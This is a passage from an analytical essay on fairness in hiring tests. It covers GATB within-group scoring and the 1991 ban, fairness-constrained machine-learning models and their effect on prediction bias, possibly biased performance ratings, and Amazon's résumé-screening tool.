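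But half the good Black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15% of the good white ones. Among poor performers, 17% of the Black carpenters passed, compared with 45% of the white ones. By this comparison, the test was unfair to Black carpenters. The test classified 71% of Black carpenters and 78% of white carpenters correctly, but this overall measure barely reveals either problem.

The sample is small and the ratings could be wrong, but the pattern fits the theorems. Richard Seymour, a lawyer at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had found similar rejection errors in GATB data for 47 jobs and concluded that the test underpredicted Black workers' performance. The committee studying the GATB replied that Seymour had confused the two comparisons. Able Black workers were more likely to fail the test than able white workers, even though its predictions for Black workers were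 not too low on average.

### The case for adjustment

The committee nevertheless agreed that using raw scores would be unfair, because the test's mistakes would fall hardest on able members of the lower-scoring groups. It thought fair use required, "at the very least", that a test's flaws not harm people already burdened by discrimination more than they harm others.

It considered two adjustments. Within-group scoring removes the whole gap between the groups' averages. The other, performance-based scoring, removes only the gap among people who would perform equally well, which is close to Cole's criterion. Let m be the score gap in standard deviations and r the validity. If one line predicts performance for both groups, the performance gap is rm. Performance then accounts for r × rm of the score gap, which leaves

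m − r²m = (1 − r²)m

This is the amount to add to each minority applicant's score. With a gap of one standard deviation and a validity of 0.3, the addition is 0.91, so the two adjustments hardly differ. With a validity of 0.9 it would be 0.19, and a perfect test would need no adjustment. Within-group scoring would overcompensate if the test's validity were much higher.

The National Academies committee estimated the effects of each adjustment in two scenarios in which 30% of applicants were minority. In the first, a given score predicted the same performance in both groups. In the second, using one prediction line for both groups overpredicted minority workers' performance, as the GATB data suggested. The table shows the correlation between score and performance across both groups combined, and the share of minority applicants an office would refer if it referred 20% of majority applicants.

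| Score used | Correlation, same line | Minority referred | Correlation, overprediction | Minority referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.22 | 4% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Within-group | 0.20 | 20% | 0.18 | 18% |
| Performance-based | 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 16% |

Within-group scoring lowers the correlation by about a tenth in the first scenario and a fifth in the second. Because the gain from testing is proportional to the correlation, an employer would lose about the same fraction of the test's benefit. On a rating scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, the loss in the second scenario is about half a point per hire if the employer hires one applicant in three, and about one point if it hires one in twenty. The committee judged the harm to minority applicants from using raw scores "out of all proportion" to the gain in performance. That seems right for the less selective employers. For the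 most selective, much depends on which scenario is true, and the committee didn't think it could determine that from its data.

### The objections

The Justice Department objected on grounds of law and principle. In a 1986 letter quoted in the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, William Bradford Reynolds, then head of the department's civil rights division, held that racial preferences were lawful only as a last resort, to remedy "persistent and egregious discrimination" by a specific employer. The Employment Service adjusted scores for every employer, whether or not that employer had ever discriminated. Delahunty's *Perspectives on within-group scoring* (1988) sets out the department's constitutional and statutory arguments.

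The Lawyers' Committee answered that courts had already approved score adjustments. In 1980 an appeals court had let New York's prison service add 250 points to each minority candidate's score on a promotion exam. But the court had evidence that the written part of that exam underpredicted minority candidates' performance. The GATB tended to overpredict it, so the case was a weak precedent for adjusting GATB scores. Other courts had rejected adjustments, and the Academy's committee declined to say who was right.

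Adjustment also meant that some white applicants lost a referral that their raw scores would have earned them. The committee proposed referring everyone who would make the list under either method. In its example, an employer asks for four candidates. Under raw scores, it would get three white candidates and one Black candidate, and under within-group scores, one white candidate and three Black candidates. Under the combined plan, the employer gets six candidates, three from each group, and chooses among them. No one loses a referral, although the committee conceded that white applicants could still complain of facing more competition.

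The committee stressed that prediction errors hurt low scorers of every race. Without extra points, an able white applicant with a low score is as likely to miss out as an able Black applicant with the same score, yet only the Black applicant gets them. The committee justified this difference by the history of discrimination against Black Americans, and a validity study cannot show whether that justification is sufficient.

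Some critics cared most about the secrecy. In 1990 Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, and her co-author Blits drew attention to the practice. According to *The Score*, from the advocacy group the National Association of Scholars, they were concerned that employers relied on the scores to predict performance, often without knowing that they had been adjusted. The committee had called it deceptive not to tell applicants about the adjustment, and it had already proposed a remedy. Each person would get a within-group percentile, with the group named, and an estimate of their chance of being a better-than-average worker. In an example in the National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, that chance was 40% for an applicant in the middle of the Black group and 50% for one in the middle of the "other" group. An employer could then see both the difference between the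 groups and how little the test revealed about any one person.

The Employment Service never got to try this on a large scale. In the summer of 1990 a whistle-blower gave the conversion tables to a newspaper in Richmond, Virginia. According to Reason, Larry Holman, an unemployed warehouse supervisor, had taken the test there in December 1989, and an employer put his application aside because of low scores. Holman did not know the scores were relative to the "other" group. Nobody can say whether his raw scores would have earned him an interview, and he had no way to find out. On 10 July 1990 the Labor Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, announced a two-year suspension of the test. About 30 state agencies were still using it at the end of 1991, however, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

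### The 1991 ban

Congress settled the dispute with section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids anyone selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions to adjust candidates' test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. On 18 December 1991, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Policy on Selection and Referral Techniques for Employment and Training Programs* ordered programmes funded by the department to stop within-group scoring and every other racial or ethnic adjustment of GATB scores.

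The ban rules out the simplest ways of getting equal outcomes from an existing test. An employer can't report percentiles within racial groups, add points for members of one group, or set a lower cutoff for them. Read literally, the ban also blocks some changes that would make a test more accurate. If a test underpredicts women's performance by five points, adding five points to every woman's score would correct this, but it would still be an adjustment based on sex.

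The limits of the ban were unclear at first. Much like the committee's combined plan, Wisconsin's expanded certification added candidates from under-represented groups to the list of top scorers sent to a hiring manager. The state's Attorney General concluded in *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992) that Congress had not clearly meant to outlaw this practice when it banned different cutoffs.

Tool builders can still change the test itself. Illinois had tried this with its licensing exams for insurance agents after a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company. From 1985 the exam's developers favoured questions on which Black and white candidates did about equally well. Over three years this narrowed the gap only modestly. Gaps tend to be smallest on very easy and very hard questions, which do little to separate candidates of middling ability, and the settlement also steered the developers away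 from the hard ones. The National Academies committee warned that choosing questions this way would make a test less reliable and less valid. In *Racially Gerrymandering the Content of Police Tests*, Gottfredson (1996) made a similar complaint about a police entrance exam and blamed the Justice Department for pressing psychologists to make tests less related to merit.

Employers can also set a low cutoff for everyone and choose at random among those who pass, as the Employment Service did before 1981. The ban allows this because it ignores race. In the committee's first scenario, it cut the correlation with performance from 0.22 to 0.13 or less, a far bigger loss than within-group scoring caused. The offices would still have referred minority applicants at a much lower rate.

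## What happens when machine learning is told to equalise outcomes?

Developers generally take the 1991 ban to mean that a tool must not use an applicant's race or sex when it scores them. They can still use data on race and sex while building the tool. Old employee records often include each person's group, so a developer can search for a model that would have selected the groups at similar rates, then remove the group labels before the model scores anyone new. Computer scientists call this fairness-aware machine learning.

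### The best score under a constraint

An ordinary model learns by trying many settings and keeping the ones that predict performance with the least error. Training a fairness-aware model also penalises any setting whose adverse-impact ratio is below the level the employer wants, and a bigger shortfall brings a bigger penalty. The training software calculates this ratio from how many people in each group the model would have selected from the old records. Training therefore produces a model that is somewhat less accurate but avoids the penalty.

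There are many ways to set up the penalty, but Zhang and colleagues proved that the best possible result always has the same form. If x is everything the tool knows about an applicant, the score is

f(x) = E(Y | X = x) + λ × P(minority | X = x)

The first term of the score is the applicant's expected performance, which is all a plain model would use. The second is the probability that someone with this record belongs to the minority group, multiplied by a weight λ that is zero or more. For any required ratio, there is some λ for which hiring the highest scorers gives the best average performance the data allow.

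To see where the formula comes from, suppose an employer has 100 places and two equally large groups of applicants. A ratio of at least 0.8 then means hiring at least 45 people from the minority group. The tool can't see which group an applicant belongs to, so it counts probabilities instead. An applicant whose record suggests a 70% chance of belonging to the minority group counts as 0.7 of a minority hire. The employer wants the 100 people with the highest total forecast performance whose probabilities add up to at least 45. The usual method is to give the requirement a weight, λ, in units of performance, and raise λ until the requirement is met.

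The constrained score works like Darlington's fixed bonus for everyone in a group, except that each applicant's bonus is multiplied by their probability of being in the group.

### Why the same score stops meaning the same thing

Suppose 200 people, half of them from a minority group, apply for 100 jobs. Based on their records, they fall into two types of 100 each. Type A applicants have a forecast rating of 55, and 20 of them are from the minority group. Type B applicants have a forecast rating of 52, and 80 of them are from the minority group. Within each type, minority and non-minority applicants perform equally well.

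A plain model selects all of type A, 20 minority and 80 majority applicants, for a ratio of 0.25. With λ set to 5, type A scores 55 + 5 × 0.2 = 56 and type B scores 52 + 5 × 0.8 = 56, so all applicants are tied. If the employer breaks the tie by lot, it will hire about 50 people of each type and about 50 from each group. The ratio rises to 1.0, and average performance falls from 55 to 53.5.

But a score of 56 now predicts different performance in the two groups. Minority applicants with that score average 52.6 because most of them are type B, while majority applicants with that score average 54.4 because most of them are type A. An employer that expected 53.5 from everyone with that score would overrate the minority applicants by 0.9 points and underrate the majority applicants by the same amount, which did not happen with the plain forecast.

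The constraint also hurts some of the people it is meant to help. The plain model would have hired all 20 minority applicants of type A. The constrained model hires about 10 of them and gives jobs to about 10 majority applicants of type B, who have lower forecasts. It rejects the other type A minority applicants because their records look like those of majority applicants.

An employer that could see group membership would avoid this. It would hire all 20 minority applicants of type A, 30 minority applicants of type B, and 50 majority applicants of type A. Equal selection rates would then reduce average performance by 0.9 points, to 54.1, instead of by 1.5 points.

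Zhang and colleagues give two exceptions in which the constraint causes no differential prediction. In the first, λ is zero because the plain model already meets the required ratio. In the second, applicants' group can't be inferred from their records, so everyone gets the same bonus and the ranking doesn't change.

They call the resulting bias "a mathematical certainty" in all other cases, which is too strong. Their argument works when the plain forecast is right for both groups. If the forecast is too low for the minority group, the bonus can correct the error. In the example above, suppose minority applicants of each type performed 2.8 points better than majority applicants of the same type. With λ at 5, minority and majority applicants who scored 56 would then both average 53.5 in performance. An employer therefore needs to know how the plain model errs before judging whether a constraint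 would make the forecasts worse.

The constraint also works only if the tool has more than one piece of information about each applicant. Suppose it has a single test, on which two equally large groups average 50 and 45 with a standard deviation of 10, and each extra point on the test adds half a point to the forecast. An extra point also lowers the probability of belonging to the lower-scoring group, by at most 1.25 percentage points. Any λ below 40 therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same people are hired. Above 40, the score falls as test results rise over part of the range, so an applicant could lose a job by answering one more question correctly. Zhang and colleagues plot a similar case in which the score reverses direction.

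### Zhang and colleagues' simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial Black and white applicants. Each applicant had five scores (a biographical questionnaire, a cognitive test, conscientiousness, integrity and a structured interview) and a job performance rating. The researchers varied the learning algorithm, the amount of training data, the share of applicants hired, the size of the group gaps and the required ratio, which was 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0. They ran each of the 216 combinations 20 times, for a total of 4,320 runs.

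The regression test found significant predictive bias in 89.6% of the runs. The bias was mostly a difference in intercepts, with a common regression line overpredicting Black applicants' performance. Slopes differed significantly in only 10.7% of the runs. The choice of algorithm and the amount of data made little difference, as one would expect if the bias comes from the training goal rather than poor engineering. Stricter ratios and more selective employers made the bias worse.

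Some of this bias may predate the constraint. *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Xu and Zhang, lists the inputs for a simulation that follows the same published procedure. With those inputs, a forecast made without the constraint would overpredict Black applicants' performance by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The 89.6% is therefore not a measure of how often the constraint created the bias, although the constraint does explain why the bias grew as the required ratio rose.

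For an employer hiring 30% of applicants, Zhang and colleagues also found that raising the required ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced validity from 0.48 to 0.37. If ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the benefit of using the score instead of a lottery falls from about 5.6 points per hire to 4.3. At required ratios of 0.7 and above, the constrained model dropped more than 20% of the minority applicants whom the plain model would have selected.

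This loss is much larger than the one from separate cutoffs in the earlier example with realistic figures, which was at most 0.4 points. The examples differ in other ways, but Xu and Zhang directly measured the loss from hiding group membership. They compared a constrained model with an ideal employer that knew each applicant's group and had to meet the same ratio. These are the results, with performance in standard deviations, when 20% of applicants were from the minority group and the employer hired 10% of all applicants:

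| Required ratio | Average performance, group visible | Average performance, group hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Raising the ratio from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers performance by 0.04 standard deviations if the employer can see the groups and by 0.19 if it can't. Across all 54 conditions, hiding the groups lowered average performance by 17.7%. In these models, most of the performance loss from equalising outcomes comes from hiding the groups.

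Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with real pre-employment results for entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The standardised gap in performance between majority and minority workers was only 0.11, so the constraint required a smaller adjustment. The resulting bias was smaller but still common, and the slopes differed more than in the simulation. The line was flatter for minority workers, so a higher score was a weaker sign of better performance for them.

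### Changing the training data

A developer can also edit the records the algorithm learns from, without changing the algorithm itself. In a second study in the same article, Zhang and colleagues tried oversampling, which means adding extra copies of successful minority applicants' records. Their data covered 2,501 applicants for service jobs in the United States and included transcripts of recorded interviews and answers to a personality questionnaire. The employer had passed 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants to the next stage. Raising the Black pass rate to 60% in these records takes about 250 duplicates.

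They trained 9,702 models and found that the method works only slightly. At a 50% selection rate, the most accurate model trained on the original records had a Black–white ratio of 0.72 and agreed with the employer's decisions 70.6% of the time. Training on records in which all three groups passed at the same rate raised the ratio to 0.75 and lowered agreement to 69.3%. The researchers then edited the records so that Black and Hispanic applicants passed 1.4 times as often as white applicants. The ratio for all non-white applicants rose from 0.69 to 0.79, still just below four-fifths, and agreement fell by 2.7 percentage points.

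Artificial applicants generated by software worked about as well as duplicates of real ones. The effect was probably small because the model isn't given applicants' race or ethnicity. Extra copies can change its scores only through words and answers that are more common among Black and Hispanic applicants, and most words and answers are common in every group.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with the employer's screeners, because the data did not include job performance. The screeners passed Black applicants at a lower rate, and a model that agrees with them less often could be worse or better at predicting performance.

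### Removing predictors and penalising gaps

The best data on job performance come from a study by five employees of HireVue, which sells video-interview software to employers. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues analysed video interviews from 32,989 people who applied to teach at a single American organisation. The organisation had hired 13,518 of them and rated their teaching. The researchers converted each interview transcript into 16,285 numbers, most of which recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word.

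With that many predictors, a plain model can easily pick up group membership. Rottman and colleagues give the example of a job in which men receive lower ratings. The phrase "my husband" would then help predict performance, only because most people who say it are women.

They tried two remedies. The first removes predictors in rounds. It ranks each predictor by how much it adds to the gaps between groups relative to how much it adds to the forecast, deletes the worst 100, retrains the model and repeats. The second keeps every predictor but changes what the model minimises:

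total cost = prediction error + α × (size of the weights) + β × (gaps between groups)

The α term is a standard guard against fitting noise. The last term squares the difference between each group's average score and the overall average, then adds up the squares for race, sex and age groups. A larger β shrinks these differences more.

The table shows the results for Black and white applicants. The adverse-impact ratio again assumes bell-shaped scores and an employer that selects the top 20% of white applicants. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how far a common line overpredicts Black teachers' ratings.

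| Model | Validity | Black–white gap | Adverse-impact ratio | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 predictors removed | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The penalty works better than removing words. Both can nearly eliminate the gap, but removal lowers validity by 0.14 and the penalty by 0.07. Removal discards a word even if it predicted performance well, whereas the penalty can reduce the word's weight and adjust the others to compensate. With β at 3, the tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule at this cutoff while keeping 90% of its validity.

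Overprediction rises under both methods, as the theorem implies. Black teachers' ratings were on average 0.44 standard deviations lower than white teachers'. Once the groups' scores hardly differ, nearly all of that difference must appear as a gap between the prediction lines, and the overprediction of 0.42 is close to the full amount. Rottman and colleagues report this overprediction and consider it desirable if the difference in ratings comes from biased measurement, but less so if it reflects real performance.

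These results come from a vendor's own data, and the validity figures cover only people who were hired. The vendor also had no record of applicants' race, so its software estimated it from names and video stills, with a reported accuracy of 87%. Errors in those estimates probably made the gaps look somewhat smaller than they were. Still, the study has performance ratings for thousands of people, which few studies of machine-learning hiring tools have, and its comparison of the two methods seems sound because both used the same data.

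### Pareto weighting

Employers that combine a few ordinary tests can take a simpler approach and change how much each test counts. For every adverse-impact ratio, there is a set of weights that gives the highest validity. Psychologists call these sets Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other weights would improve either the ratio or the validity without harming the other. The employer picks a compromise from the full list of these sets.

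For example, suppose an employer combines scores from a cognitive test and an integrity test. By the revised figures given earlier, both have a validity of 0.31, but the Black–white gap is 0.79 on the cognitive test and 0.10 on the integrity test. Suppose also that the two scores are uncorrelated within each group and that, when weighted to best predict performance, they predict it equally well for both groups. The employer again selects the top 20% of white applicants.

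| Weights (cognitive : integrity) | Validity | Gap | Adverse-impact ratio | Gap between prediction lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0 : 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

Doubling the weight of the integrity test raises the ratio from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowers validity only slightly. Each further improvement in the ratio lowers validity by more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which Pareto weights produced up to twice the proportion of minority hires as other ways of weighting the tests, with the same expected performance. They also introduce a free online tool that handles three goals at once, such as performance, staff retention and adverse impact.

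The last column of the table contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim elsewhere in the article that a linear model, which simply adds up weighted scores, never causes predictive bias if its inputs are unbiased. The claim is true when the weights are chosen to give the best forecast, but not when they are chosen to narrow the gap. Moving weight away from the cognitive test discards information about performance that differs between the groups, and the difference reappears as a gap between the prediction lines.

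### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Some computer scientists think that talk of a trade-off gives employers too easy an excuse. Many models can predict equally well from the same data, which is called model multiplicity. These models make different mistakes about different people, so some have smaller group gaps than others. A developer that stops at the first accurate model may be causing a disparity that it could have avoided with almost no loss of accuracy.

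HireVue's data offer some support for this. Before trying to reduce any gaps, Rottman and colleagues built nine models using different algorithms and different parts of the transcripts. Validity ranged from 0.50 to 0.56 and the Black–white gap from 0.55 to 0.62. One model was slightly better than another on both measures, with a validity of 0.52 rather than 0.51 and a gap of 0.55 rather than 0.62. But none of the nine came close to satisfying the four-fifths rule at a selective cutoff, so picking the best of a few ordinary models would not have achieved much.

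A deliberate search does better. With β at 0.3, the penalised model's gap was a third smaller than the plain model's, and the drop in validity, from 0.556 to 0.543, was not statistically significant. At the weights that give the highest validity, a small change hardly lowers validity, just as a short step from the top of a rounded hill hardly changes one's height. The gap is not flat at those weights, so it starts to shrink at once. In the example with two tests, changing the weights from 1:1 to 0.7:1 lowers validity by 1.5% and the gap by 15%.

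This does not refute the theorem that a constrained score will tend to forecast differently for the two groups. Multiplicity means only that a smaller gap may involve little or no loss of validity. Both can be true because, as earlier sections showed, the performance gap equals the validity times the score gap, plus the gap between the prediction lines.

The performance gap is a fact about the applicants, so choosing another model can't change it. If two models have the same validity, the one with the smaller score gap must overpredict the lower-performing group's performance by more. In HireVue's data, the step that barely reduced validity still raised overprediction from 0.13 to 0.24.

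A search can improve both equal outcomes and equal prediction if the first model underrated the minority group, because narrowing the score gap then also brings the two groups' prediction lines closer together. Both can also improve if the developer finds new information that raises validity. For example, if the performance gap is 0.28, a single prediction line for both groups requires a score gap of 0.63 at a validity of 0.44, but only 0.46 at a validity of 0.60.

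A search can also find a gap that is small only by luck. The more models a developer compares on the same records, the more likely the selected model is to fit those records by chance. Zhang and colleagues report an extreme case from earlier research on Pareto weights. When the weights were based on 40 people and chosen to favour diversity as much as possible, the predicted adverse-impact ratio was 2.15, but the ratio in new data was 0.91. With 500 people, the ratio fell by 0.08 at most. A developer should therefore check the chosen model on people whose records were not used to choose it.

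### When a manager makes the final choice

Most of these calculations assume that the tool decides who gets the job. Employers often use software only to choose whom to interview, and Xu and Zhang argue that developers should build constrained models for that use. An interviewer can catch a weak candidate whom the software let through, so the software can take more risks. In their simulation, the software selected two or three times as many people as the employer would hire, and the employer then chose among them using a structured interview. Hiding group membership from the software lowered hires' average performance by only 1.8%, compared with 17.7% when the software made the final choice.

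This result depends on Xu and Zhang's assumption that interviewers know each candidate's group and may accept a lower standard from minority candidates to reach the required ratio. The law bars the software from making this adjustment, and interviewers who made it would face much the same legal objection.

In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) consider managers who make no such adjustment. The software draws up a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women, and the manager then hires whoever seems best, regardless of sex. Men and women are equally able in the model, but more men apply.

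The result depends on how closely the manager agrees with the software. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, the software shortlists the best 100 of each, and the manager hires 20 people. If the manager ranks everyone as the software does, the 20 hires will be the top 20 of the original 1,000, or about 14 men and 6 women. The employer would have hired the same people without the balanced shortlist, because the women it added rank below them. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the software's, everyone on the shortlist is equally likely to be hired, so the hires will be about 10 men and 10 women.

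To find out where real employers fall between these extremes, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of nearly 800,000 applications to eight American technology companies. They trained one model to imitate the companies' screening decisions and another to imitate the managers' decisions after a first interview. The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43. The researchers then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants.

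| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on shortlist | Women after first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Human resources | 41% | 50% | 46% |

On average, the managers' choices undid about half of the increase. The simulated managers treated men and women alike, though an observer who saw women's share fall from 50% to 41% might think the managers were sexist.

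Jobs where the software agreed more closely with the manager generally had fewer women getting through. This pattern is weaker when whole fields are compared. Finance had the highest agreement, at 0.49, but its balanced shortlist closed two-thirds of the gap to an equal split, compared with about half in engineering.

A balanced shortlist goes further than equal selection rates because it includes the same number of men and women however many of each apply. When Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated equal selection rates instead, the share of women among hires fell. In these companies' records, women who applied were more likely than men to reach the shortlist, so equalising the rates removed this advantage. Requiring equal error rates made little difference, because the software's errors were already similar for men and women.

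The most effective method in their simulations still picked equal numbers of men and women, but chose them so that the two groups would likely look about equally good to the manager. This consistently led to the most women being hired, with little loss of quality. The evidence on quality is weak, however, because the companies' data did not include job performance and the researchers had to generate it artificially.

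All of these balanced shortlists use different cutoffs for men and women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis treat them as a softer and more acceptable policy than hiring quotas, but the 1991 ban covers cutoffs on employment tests as well as final decisions. They assume that managers would judge candidates the same way after learning that the shortlist had been balanced, though they cite research in which people assumed that the beneficiaries of affirmative action were less competent.

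## What if the measure of job performance is itself biased?

Every version of equal accuracy compares a tool's output with a later measure of performance. If that measure is unfair to one group, the comparison can hide a tool's bias or make a good tool look biased. Thorndike raised this problem in 1971, and Hutchinson and Mitchell quote his complaint that earlier discussions of fairness had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" measure. The SAT has been found to overpredict Black students' college grades, and Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest this may be because the SAT is biased, but less so than the grades.

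### A sound test and unfair ratings

Suppose two groups of employees, A and B, are the same size and do their jobs equally well. Before hiring them, the employer gave them an unbiased test, on which both groups averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The test's validity is 0.5 in each group. Fair ratings would also average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, but supervisors mark everyone in group B down by 2.5 points, or 0.25 standard deviations.

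The line relating ratings to scores is then 25 + 0.5S for group A and 22.5 + 0.5S for group B. A single line for both groups runs halfway between these and overpredicts group B's ratings by 1.25 points. An analyst who applies Cleary's definition will conclude that the test is biased in favour of group B, although the only bias is in the supervisors' ratings.

Acting on that conclusion would harm group B. To make one line fit both groups, the employer would have to take 5 points off every score in group B, since each point of score corresponds to half a point of rating. The 1991 ban forbids doing this openly, but a model trained on the ratings could do something similar by lowering scores for words and schools that are more common in group B. With a cutoff of 60, the employer would select 15.9% of group A and 6.7% of group B, even though the two groups are equally good at the job.

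Now suppose that the supervisors are fair and group B really does perform 2.5 points worse. The test originally showed a five-point gap, which a vendor removed by within-group scoring. As before, both groups average 50 on the reported score, their ratings average 50 and 47.5, and the prediction lines are 2.5 points apart. Because the records look the same, no statistic calculated from scores, ratings and group membership can distinguish the two situations, however many employees there are.

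Errors in the hiring test and in supervisors' ratings can also cancel out. If the groups are equally able, but the hiring test scores group B five points too low and supervisors rate group B 2.5 points too low, a single line fits everyone and the regression test detects no bias.

Comparing error rates doesn't avoid the problem. If a rating of 50 counts as good performance, half of group B should reach it, but only 40% do. So a tenth of the group are good employees whom the records list as poor ones. Whenever the tool rejects someone like them, an auditor will count the rejection as correct.

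### Do ratings exaggerate the gap?

Researchers can look for bias by comparing ratings with results that nobody has to judge, such as units produced or days absent. McKay and McDaniel, in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, pooled 572 comparisons of Black and white workers. White workers' performance averaged 0.28 standard deviations higher in subjective ratings and 0.22 higher on objective measures. Without the GATB studies, which relied almost entirely on ratings, both figures are 0.21.

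That result is weaker evidence than it seems that supervisors are unbiased, because ratings are noisier than counts, and noise makes a gap measured in standard deviations look smaller. After a rough correction for noise, the gap is 0.40 standard deviations in ratings and 0.27 on objective measures, or 0.33 and 0.27 without the GATB studies. The gap on objective measures also depends heavily on which measure an employer uses. In this table, a positive gap means white workers did better.

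| Performance measure | Black–white gap | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge test | 0.53 | 9 |
| Work sample | 0.42 | 23 |
| Rating of overall performance | 0.35 | 302 |
| Rating of core tasks | 0.21 | 93 |
| Rating of helpfulness beyond assigned duties | 0.13 | 31 |
| Attendance and punctuality | 0.09 | 20 |
| Avoiding dismissal | −0.30 | 6 |

These rows come from different workplaces, and the last is based on only 1,336 people. Still, an employer that measured performance by whether workers avoided dismissal might find that a cognitive test underpredicts Black workers' performance, while one that measured it with a job knowledge test would probably find that the cognitive test overpredicts it.

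The performance gaps tended to be wider on measures that correlated more strongly with cognitive test scores. McKay and McDaniel infer that differences in cognitive ability may contribute to the gap, though they call their explanations largely speculative. Supervisors' prejudice alone would not obviously make the gaps wider on those measures. However, a written test of job knowledge may share the flaws of the written hiring test, and comparing the two would not reveal them.

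A better approach is to compare ratings and objective results for the same workers. Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, found 53 samples that had both. Overall, the racial gaps were similar in the two measures. For results such as output and complaints, however, the gap was 0.22 in ratings and 0.16 in objective records, according to McKay and McDaniel's summary. If ratings exaggerate the gap by 0.06, that would explain just over a third of the 0.16 difference between the prediction lines in the earlier calculation for cognitive tests.

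Later reviews disagree even about this. McKay and McDaniel cite a 2002 review that put the gap at 0.30 in ratings and 0.12 on objective measures. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, concluded that the two kinds of measure show very similar gaps. For quantity of work, they found a wider gap in objective records (0.32) than in ratings (0.09), but the first figure comes from only three samples and the second from five.

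Objective records can be unfair too. A salesperson with a poor territory will sell less, and a police officer on a quiet beat will make fewer arrests. McKay and McDaniel call this opportunity bias, but their data did not let them measure it. Pay is another doubtful measure. *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (Castilla, 2008) used personnel records from a large service company and found that women and minority employees received smaller raises than white men with the same performance evaluations. A model trained to predict salary growth there would learn that difference as if it were a difference in merit.

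### Does the rater's race matter?

Raters tend to favour their own group. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (1985) pooled 74 studies with white raters and 14 with Black raters. Its results convert to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations in favour of white workers among white raters, and 0.45 in favour of Black workers among Black raters. In workplaces, the effect was more likely where Black employees were a small minority.

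At least 60 of the studies with white raters had no data from Black raters, so most of this comparison involves different workers. If both groups had rated the same workers, the difference would mean that at least one group was biased. A six-year study by Educational Testing Service found a similar pattern. According to *Study Explodes Employment Test Myths*, supervisors were most lenient towards workers of their own ethnic group, and Black supervisors' ratings agreed best with tests and work samples.

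In *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, Stauffer and Buckley (2005) re-examined the data behind their profession's belief that supervisors' ratings are free of racial bias and concluded that the belief is mistaken.

Some evidence points the other way. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, combined 25 studies and found that ratings correlated more strongly with measures of work performance for Black workers than for white workers. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the correlation would be the same if a supervisor took the same number of points off every Black worker's rating. Mracek (2011), in *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*, tested for bias more directly by treating hands-on performance tests as the true standard. White supervisors did not mark minority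 workers down, and both supervisors and colleagues rated them too generously. McKay and McDaniel mention that managers may avoid giving low ratings because they fear a discrimination claim.

These studies give strong reason not to treat ratings as neutral, but they don't establish the size or even the direction of the average error. There is also a gap on objective measures, which suggests that biased ratings don't fully explain the gap in performance.

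### Amazon's résumé tool

Developers who lack performance data sometimes train a model on past hiring decisions, which makes recruiters' preferences the performance measure. The best-known example is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014, which rated job candidates from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with people familiar with the project.

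The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that candidates, mostly men, had submitted over ten years. The models gave little weight to common skills such as programming, and favoured verbs more typical of male engineers, such as "executed". They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

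Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but it could not be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that the recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

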